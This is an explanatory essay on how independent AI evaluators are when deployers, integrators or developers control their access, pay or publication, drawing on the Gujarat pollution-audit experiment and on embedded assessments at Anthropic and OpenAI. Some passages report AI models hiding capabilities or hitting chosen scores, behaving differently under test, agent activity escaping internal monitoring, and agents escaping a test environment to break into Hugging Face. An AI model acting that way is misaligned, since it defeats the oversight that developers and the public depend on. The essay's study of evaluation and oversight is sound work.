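# Evaluator Independence When AI Evaluations Run Through Deployers, Integrators or the Deciding Organisation

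## The parties to an AI evaluation and what independence means

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. Methods include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and studies of how a system performs in a particular setting, such as a clinic or call centre. Organisations use the results to make decisions, such as whether a developer should release a model or a hospital should buy a diagnostic tool. The people making these decisions have seldom run the tests themselves, so they rely on an evaluator to test the system and report the findings. The evaluator may be a person, a team, an organisation or, increasingly, another AI system.

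The value of that report depends on whether the evaluator could have found and reported an unwelcome result. Financial auditing and product certification have long had rules on this, known as independence rules, but AI evaluation has fewer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers hold and protect the data, logs and model access that tests need. Those developers therefore largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results.

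### Who takes part

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant that reads customer complaints, drafts replies and flags the complaints that a human must handle. An integrator sells such a product. It rents the language model from a developer and adds instructions, content filters and a search tool over the bank's documents. Before the bank signs, the integrator hires an evaluator. The evaluator sends test complaints to the integrator's staging endpoint (a trial copy of the product, separate from the live service), grades the replies with another model from the same family as the assistant's, and reads the logs that the integrator supplies. The evaluator reports no problems, and the bank's risk committee must decide whether to go ahead.

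The bank is the deployer because it will use the assistant in its own service, and through its committee it is also the deciding organisation. The integrator runs the staging endpoint, while the developer or a cloud company probably hosts the model. The committee will read the report now, and a financial regulator or an aggrieved customer might read it a year from now with different questions.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A developer that sells its own chatbot and commissions its own tests is also the deployer and the deciding organisation. An integrator can also become a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as a developer any company that significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities, whether by further training or by adding major features such as tool use, so an integrator that lets the complaints assistant issue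 refunds may qualify. Organisations that only adopt AI have a more practical problem, according to Kalkar and colleagues. They need tests in their own setting but rarely have the developer's information to conduct them.

### How the evaluator reaches the system

Direct access is the simplest path. The evaluator queries the model through the developer's programming interface or, if the developer has published the model's weights, runs a copy on its own computers. Only an evaluator with its own copy can work without the developer's permission, because the developer can monitor, change or close the interface.

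An evaluator can also work inside the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such "embedded" evaluators and giving them access like an employee's. These evaluators can see material that no outside user sees, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over their access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility.

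An evaluator may also work further from the developer, testing a deployer's finished product much as a customer would use it. The evaluator then sees the whole service but can hardly tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the filter or the search tool. An integrator's test endpoint, as in the bank's case, may offer more control over the settings, but the integrator decides how closely the test copy resembles the live system.

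Finally, an evaluator may contribute to a test that someone else runs. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model itself.

An evaluation is mediated when another party controls the evaluator's access to the system, its data or its results. The report then depends partly on that party's conduct. This is not a defect in itself, since the access that depends most on the developer's goodwill may also be the deepest.

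### Assurance, and the trouble with "third party"

The committee wants assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim about the system. The integrator's brochure already contains the claim, but the committee needs good reason to believe it. Usage varies, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to the activities that produce this confidence. In that paper's usage, an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes after deployment, while assurance also covers the process of building the system and continues throughout its life.

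People often try to convey how much confidence a check deserves by naming who carried it out. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which covers testing, inspection and certification. A first-party activity is one performed by the provider of the object being assessed. A second-party activity is performed by someone with a user interest in the object, such as a purchaser. A third-party activity is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. An outside body's work still counts as first-party if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control. The standard's example is a consultant who performs a company's internal audit.

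Writers on AI define "third party" differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, defines second-party auditors as contractors of the developer and third-party auditors as having no contractual relationship with it. Kim and colleagues require only that a third party be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *third party testing* in its glossary as testing by an organisation that had no part in design or implementation and is not the intended user.

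These definitions give the bank's evaluator three different labels. The table treats the integrator as the assistant's provider and developer, and adds a variant in which the bank hires the evaluator.

| Usage | The integrator hires the evaluator | The bank hires the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First party if the integrator controls the work, otherwise third | Second party if the bank controls the work, otherwise third |
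| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second party | Third party |
| Kim and colleagues | Third party | Third party |
| NIST | Third party | Third party |

Even the entry "third party" in the right-hand column of the second row may not hold if the integrator makes the evaluator sign an access agreement before opening the endpoint, because the two then have a contract. This is consistent with *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or near algorithmic auditing. It concluded that claims that a product has been audited are difficult to verify, whichever party performed the audit.

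Agreeing on one definition would help, but it would not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no property of people and money. They give three reasons why this fails for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision. An independent firm may use an auditing agent that runs on the audited company's infrastructure or holds its credentials. The auditor's AI may share a model family, tools or filters with the system it checks, so that both fail together. And the evidence usually consists of logs and traces that the audited system, its provider or its host could alter. They therefore grade an audit separately on who controls the auditor, what technology the two sides share and how well the evidence resists tampering. The bank's evaluator could have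 no financial conflict of interest and still have problems with its grading model and its logs, and readers would not learn of either problem from the words "third party" on the cover.

### Independence in fact, in appearance and over time

ISO/IEC defines independence narrowly, as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An employee of the integrator may therefore test the assistant impartially without being independent, while an evaluator that nobody controls may have prejudged AI products.

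Accountants also distinguish between independence in fact, which is a state of mind free from influence, and independence in appearance. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the profession's international ethics code, explains that auditors need both because nobody else can inspect their state of mind. To be independent in appearance, an auditor must be someone whom a reasonable and informed third party would regard as independent. Even an honest auditor can fail this test. For example, the US Government Accountability Office's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* says that an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit that programme.

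The accountants' code lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Most of them apply easily to AI evaluations. The bank's evaluator faces a self-interest threat if it hopes to win the integrator's next contract, and a self-review threat if it advised on the filters it is now testing. In IFAC's example of intimidation, a chief executive threatens to fire the audit firm if it needs extra time on some transactions. An evaluator that asks for two more weeks on the staging endpoint could be threatened in the same way.

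AI complicates the test of appearance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that credible evaluation requires "visible independence" from the company under evaluation. That demand is workable for ownership and fees, but a blind spot shared by two models of the same family appears in no declaration of interests, and the evaluator may not know of it. An evaluator can therefore judge freely and have no apparent conflict of interest, yet use a model with the same bias as the one it evaluates.

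Adan and colleagues define independence by more than state of mind and relationships. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the system's developers or the organisations that provide the test infrastructure. To support this freedom, they must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep assessing over time. Adan and colleagues treat all three conditions as necessary. An evaluator may be free to publish but have computing credits that are about to expire, or it may own plenty of hardware but work under a contract that restricts its findings.

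This standard is demanding, but its wider definition of independence seems more useful than the ISO/IEC wording to someone who has to rely on the report. If the integrator closes the staging endpoint when the engagement ends, even an evaluator with free judgement cannot check the integrator's explanation of a strange result. If the developer updates the model the following quarter and nobody retests the assistant, the committee is relying on a finding about an earlier version. One can object that the wider definition treats capacity as part of independence. Under the ISO/IEC wording, an evaluator that nobody controls is independent even if it lacks capacity.

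### Neither competence nor access

Independence is a reason to trust an evaluator's findings, but it does not ensure that the evaluator finds anything useful. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, states that independence "qualifies evidence; it does not make it correct". Ghanem and Al-Bander say of their own grades that a badly designed audit with a high one provides only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, an evaluator with no ties to the integrator but no knowledge of how banks must handle complaints could test the assistant's politeness for a month and never check whether it quotes the right deadlines.

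More independent evaluators often have less access to the system they evaluate. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, notes that companies assessing themselves benefit from their access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving than outsiders. In a Marketplace interview, *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock said that internal auditors should in theory do excellent work but do not disclose what they find, that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the outsiders who would publish have the least access. Many proposals for AI auditing try to change this. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want independent auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information.

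A careful record therefore lists these properties separately. *AgentStripes* (2026), a rating scheme for AI agents, gives credit for how strongly someone has checked a rating and separately notes what type of party checked it.

### What the bank's committee may conclude

Suppose the evaluator sent 300 test complaints and its grading model flagged no serious fault. If the true fault rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 trials, that bound is about 1%. According to *R-BED*, 29 clean trials are enough if the bank can tolerate a fault rate of 10%, but it needs 2,995 if it can tolerate only 0.1%.

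That bound covers only the faults the grader flags. If the grader catches the same share *c* of real faults whatever the complaint, the bound on the true rate is roughly 1% divided by *c*. The true rate could therefore be as high as 2% if the grader catches half the faults, or 10% if it catches a tenth. A grader from the assistant's own model family may well have a low *c* for the faults the assistant makes. Nobody can work out *c* from a clean result, so someone would have to measure it, for example by planting known errors among the replies.

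The finding also has an evaluation boundary, which is the exact version, components, uses and conditions to which it applies. Kalkar and colleagues want the record to list these along with the users and affected people, the data and tools that influence the result, the division of authority between human and machine, and whatever the evaluator left out. A finding should not carry over automatically to another setting or user population. On this view, the committee has learned about one version of the staging copy, tested on 300 complaints that the evaluator chose. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. *R-BED* would let the committee mark the narrow claim as supported, within its stated bounds, provided that the evaluator fixed the tolerable rate beforehand and the evidence for the claim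 is sound. The claim the committee cares about, that the assistant is fit for the bank's customers, stays "unresolved", which does not mean that the assistant is safe.

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells some customers that the deadline for taking a complaint to the ombudsman has passed. The evaluator will miss this if the staging copy searches a tidy set of sample documents while the live service searches the bank's real, contradictory ones. The evaluator will also miss it if all the test complaints are fluently written with their dates in order, or if the grading model makes the same mistake and accepts the answer.

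The integrator could hide the fault, deliberately or accidentally. An engineer who watches the test traffic may fix the bad replies before the evaluator samples them again. A logging setting may discard the passage the assistant retrieved, which is the only record of where the deadline came from.

Alternatively, the evaluator finds the fault and includes it in the draft. The integrator has a right to comment, which is reasonable; Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors, so long as they gain no undue influence over the conclusions. The integrator replies that the fault was a configuration problem and that its engineers have fixed it. The evaluator can't check this because it no longer has access to the endpoint, and it hopes for more work from the same client, so it moves the finding to an appendix. The procurement team that chose the integrator then sends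 the committee a two-page summary without the appendix.

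## Who appoints, pays and manages the evaluator

The bank's evaluator moved an unwelcome finding to an appendix without being asked. An organisation that chooses, pays or manages an evaluator has many chances to change an evaluation's outcome, even if nobody writes anything false.

### How control changes a result

An integrator can first influence an evaluation by choosing the evaluator. It can talk to several firms and hire the one whose past reports were mildest, and that firm may then do what it considers honest work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities that the banks were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency went to another. In such a market, an evaluator gains from a reputation for leniency, even if no client ever mentions it.

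The client usually also sets the scope and the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days testing the company's Astra model before its release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, so a report based on four days of testing can be accurate but still miss a great deal.

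A fee that is too low to cover proper testing has much the same effect. The prospect of other business instead gives the evaluator something to lose. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Individual testers can also come under pressure, because their manager decides on their promotion and can take a difficult tester off the project. A client that receives the draft can ask the evaluator to soften the wording or make a finding less prominent.

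Some of these steps make the evaluator less likely to find a fault, and others make it less likely to report one. An evaluator will find fewer faults if it is weak, has a narrow scope or is short of time. The hope of another contract, or a client's comments on the draft, can lead it to leave out faults it has found. An evaluator that finds 80% of the serious faults and reports half of those tells the committee about only 40%. The two problems also need different remedies. Two more weeks of testing may reveal more faults, but the client may still be able to suppress them unless the evaluator has a contractual right to publish, and that right only helps with faults the evaluator has had time to find.

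The two problems can overlap, however. Kalkar and colleagues warn that financial and ideological commitments can influence, even unintentionally, what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. An evaluator that would never suppress a finding may still stop probing a little early for a valuable client.

### Teams inside the company

A company's own testers have the best access to the system, but their employer gains from a good result. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that this conflict of interest affects how testers design a test and interpret its results, as well as how they run it. A team that designs its own test decides what counts as a failure. The company also controls the model, and Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that people can prompt or train a model to hide a particular capability or reach a chosen score.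 In their view, the risk depends partly on whether outsiders can verify the result.

The testers' independence also depends on who they report to. Suppose the integrator's test team reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends on launching the complaints assistant in June. The team finds that the assistant misstates the ombudsman deadline. The head of product can launch anyway, or decide the fault is too minor to include in the board's summary. If the testers instead report to a risk officer who answers to the board, the head of product can still disagree with them but can't cut their budget, rate their performance or edit what the board reads.

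A separate reporting line of this kind mainly protects the testers' freedom to report what they find. It does less to help them find faults, because the product team may still decide when they get a working version and how long they have it. It also gives them no power to stop a release, so they may inform the board only after customers have received the wrong deadline. Testers who have a veto will probably seldom use it if their manager runs the product. A veto may also bring more pressure on them, because each unwelcome finding could then stop a release. A milder rule would require an executive outside the product team to answer each serious finding in writing before launch. The company could still overrule its testers, but there would be a record of who did so and why.

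Some evidence from credit ratings suggests that distance from the commercial side improves judgement. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one rating agency that both assessed securities built from bundles of debt. According to the summary in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the internal surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the business-oriented ratings team. The gap also predicted later downgrades. Nobody assigned staff to the teams at random, so part of the gap may come from who worked in each. Still, both teams had the same employer, which suggests that internal organisation can affect judgement even when ownership does not change.

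Changing an evaluator's reporting line does not remove every conflict of interest. Under AEF-1's guidance, which Kalkar and colleagues endorse, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. An internal tester who holds shares fails that rule whoever manages her. The risk officer may also hold shares, and the board has its own reasons to want the launch.

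### The Gujarat experiment

An outside firm does not report to the company's managers, but the company is often its client. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a firm that needs continued business from the companies it evaluates has a reason to assess them favourably. Pollution audits provide the best evidence on how much this matters and on what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

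In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the scheme, which began in 1996, the plant hired and paid the auditor. As formal safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

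Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other 240 continued as before and served as the control group.

For each plant in the new system, the researchers picked the auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whereas control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

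Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same kind of visit to a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second set of measurements under both systems.

The old system produced largely fictional readings. For suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the legal limit, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too. Across all pollutants, the auditors' reports showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did.

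Many of these auditors probably never took readings, so they had no bad ones to suppress. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than the usual price. If the plant and the auditor have already agreed what the report will contain, measuring is a waste of money. The arrangement therefore damaged detection as well as reporting.

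The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly 5. But auditors still placed 39% of the particulate readings in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the new system than at a control plant, so better firms joining the new system cannot explain the difference.

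Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

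The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the heaviest polluters. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant had reason to fear penalties. By the same logic, an honest evaluation would do little to improve the complaints assistant if the integrator knew that the bank's committee signed every contract regardless of the findings.

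### What the experiment cannot separate

The sample was too small to test each change alone, so every plant in the new system got the whole package. The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from random appointment, central payment, higher fees, back-checks or bonuses. Duflo and colleagues offer some weaker evidence on individual parts.

| Part of the package | Evidence on its separate effect |
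|---|---|
| Random appointment | None |
| Higher flat fee from a central pool | No direct estimate. Firms reported differently at the two groups of plants, so extra income alone did not make them honest |
| Back-checks | Tentative. Firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at control plants |
| Bonus for accuracy | Non-experimental. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, when the bonus began |

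Their economic reasoning is that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random appointment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

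The money in the pool also came from funds raised for the study, so the results do not show how auditors behave when the regulated industry finances the pool, as some proposals for AI suggest. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might in time start colluding with auditors. The regulator was nevertheless persuaded to change its rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that guidelines issued in 2015 require auditors to be assigned at random.

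### Fees and reputation in credit ratings

Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling a cheap service, but there is also evidence of bias among large, well-known firms. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two credit rating agencies gave to the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Duflo and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence of biased reporting, say that the ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The two agencies may have used different methods, which could explain a constant gap, but it is harder to see why different methods would produce a gap that grows with the money at stake.

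Reputation can also work against bias, because an evaluator known for accuracy has something to lose by shading a report. In a companion paper on the Gujarat market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with such a reputation charged more. They also expect auditors to have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, even when clients hire them. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though accuracy could bring a higher price. Duflo and colleagues add that, in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting quality reliably high without regulatory oversight. Reputation seems to restrain bias somewhat, but not enough to make it irrelevant who pays the evaluator.

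### What is known about AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations of the leading AI models typically happen because the developer invites an evaluator or commissions and pays one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". The head of policy at Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

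Payment can take forms other than a fee. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has disclosed that it works with unreleased models and gets access to AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power it uses. It says this gives it an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies", though it says it takes no other payment from them. A committee that checked only for fees would miss this dependence. Other evaluators have wider commercial ties. Accenture, for example, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic from the inside and also helps to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

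Koivula and Tlaie name several further risks. An assessor may rely on regular contracts from a single company. Its staff may hold shares in a company they used to work for, since employees often cannot sell for some time. They may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. These worries are reasonable, but Koivula and Tlaie do not measure how common these risks are or how much they affect findings.

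Some ties would not appear in a financial declaration. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. An evaluator who holds no shares in the developer and receives no fee from it might still neglect the same kinds of harm as the developer, because the people on both sides learned the subject together.

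Evaluators sometimes criticise the organisations they depend on. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the first version to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. METR (2026) had handled an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in the same way.

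Publishing both versions helps guard against quiet pressure to change a draft, because readers can see what changed after the developer responded. The episode also shows that an evaluator with much to lose can criticise a developer in public. It does not show how often this happens, because outsiders cannot count findings that evaluators drop before publication.

AI evaluation does not seem to have had an experiment like Gujarat's, which could supply that missing number. Kalkar and colleagues list the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements as a question that still needs research. Gujarat's design would also be hard to copy. A back-checker there could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same gas against a numerical limit. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, similar access and an agreed definition of a serious fault. Gujarat's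 plants also had a legal duty to submit an audit. About 30% of the plants in the new system still submitted none in each year, for reasons that included closure and disputes over eligibility, but a plant that refused risked a penalty. An AI developer that dislikes the evaluator it is assigned can often decline to be evaluated without risking one.

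## Evaluators who work inside the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily begun to host embedded evaluators, who can examine live systems, talk to the people who run them and read internal documents. In exchange, the evaluators work on the developer's premises, usually on its computers, and on terms that the developer helped to write. This arrangement makes faults easier to find, but it also gives the developer more ways to learn what the evaluators are looking for and to limit what the public hears about their work.

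*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at GovAI, proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should see about as much as the developer's own risk assessors or its senior researchers on alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already host inspectors on site, but those inspectors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack.

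### What remote tests miss

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, remotely in September 2026. It had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API and used five tasks to help judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary did not assess the model's alignment.

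Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, so it can do harm before an outsider sees it. Much of the risk depends on the procedures and controls around the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

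Developers now let AI agents write code and run experiments on their internal systems, and they use monitoring software to flag harmful actions. A remote evaluator can test the model but cannot check whether the monitor covers everything the agents do or whether anyone reads the flags. While working inside Anthropic, METR found a flaw that made some agent activity likely to escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate.

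Security is another argument for working on site. Remote evaluators need credentials, which can be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. The key opened only public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) also says that it gives details of an unreleased model only to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it under a codename. A developer may still reasonably prefer visitors to use company laptops in a locked room.

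The same security measures also let the developer watch the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising evaluators, logging their activity, screening material before it leaves the building and having lawyers review their notes. These measures protect secrets, but they could also reveal which weakness the evaluator is investigating. If an engineer then fixed it early, as could happen at the bank's staging endpoint, the report would make the system look better than it was when unobserved. Staff may also say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

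### The terms of an embedded assessment

The developer and the evaluator have to agree on what the evaluator may examine, how it will gather information, when it will visit and how long it will stay. They also need terms on legal protection, independence, publication, and where to take a serious concern. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least the monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on what those agents can do, and model alignment. Evaluators should get any further information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. This default matters because a fixed list would cover only the problems someone had anticipated.

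The paper prefers continuous assessment to a single visit. Developers change their systems all the time, and an evaluator who has left can't check whether a fix still works. Where continuous assessment is not yet possible, the paper recommends periodic reviews of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents. It also lists unannounced visits as an option. An evaluator with permanent access could do something like Gujarat's back-checks by choosing which logs to inspect, if nobody has to approve each request in advance.

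The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each draft and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and would tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions. A senior safety executive would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, evaluators would also take the worst unresolved cases to a government body.

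Developers have some reason to fear what such reports might lead to. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's records could end up in court in the same way. Only developers that volunteer for assessment take on this risk. The paper mentions reassuring them with clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. But a developer could then withdraw whenever a report was unfavourable, so readers could learn very little from a run of good reports.

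### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. METR (2026) reports that the staff member found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Outsiders have little information to check that judgement against, because METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and shared a redacted copy with only some of its own staff.

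The second assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

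The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Being on site helped the investigators notice missing data but did not give them time to study everything they received.

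OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that, apart from the redacted information, they had cut nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Both evaluators still defended what they had found, and they spoke well of the access OpenAI gave them in the end. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

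METR takes no fee from AI companies, yet it has admitted that concern about future access influenced what it wrote. That admission is some of the best available evidence of how dependence on access affects a report. An outsider cannot tell how different METR's report would have been without that concern, though this does not mean the report is misleading.

In October, METR published the results of another exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring. They also found new vulnerabilities. Short assessments can find real problems, but finding them so quickly with such small teams suggests that more remained.

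### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

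Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are partly consistent with what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports, and a contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

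The companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable. An evaluator who watches one developer train its models may learn things that would help a competitor. The evaluator will remember some of them, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem, even if the company removes them from the report. The negotiators discussed having employees observe evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would reduce leaks, but it would also tie each evaluator more closely to a single company, and the field already has few qualified people.

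Protecting secrets without hiding evidence is difficult because the same information can be both. For example, the details of how a company trains a model may explain why the model deceives its users. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can question a redaction publicly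 without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that the team works separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. The tiers let Anthropic find out whether a new evaluator can keep secrets before giving it more access. But evaluators in the lowest tier have a reason to please Anthropic, because it decides whether they move up.

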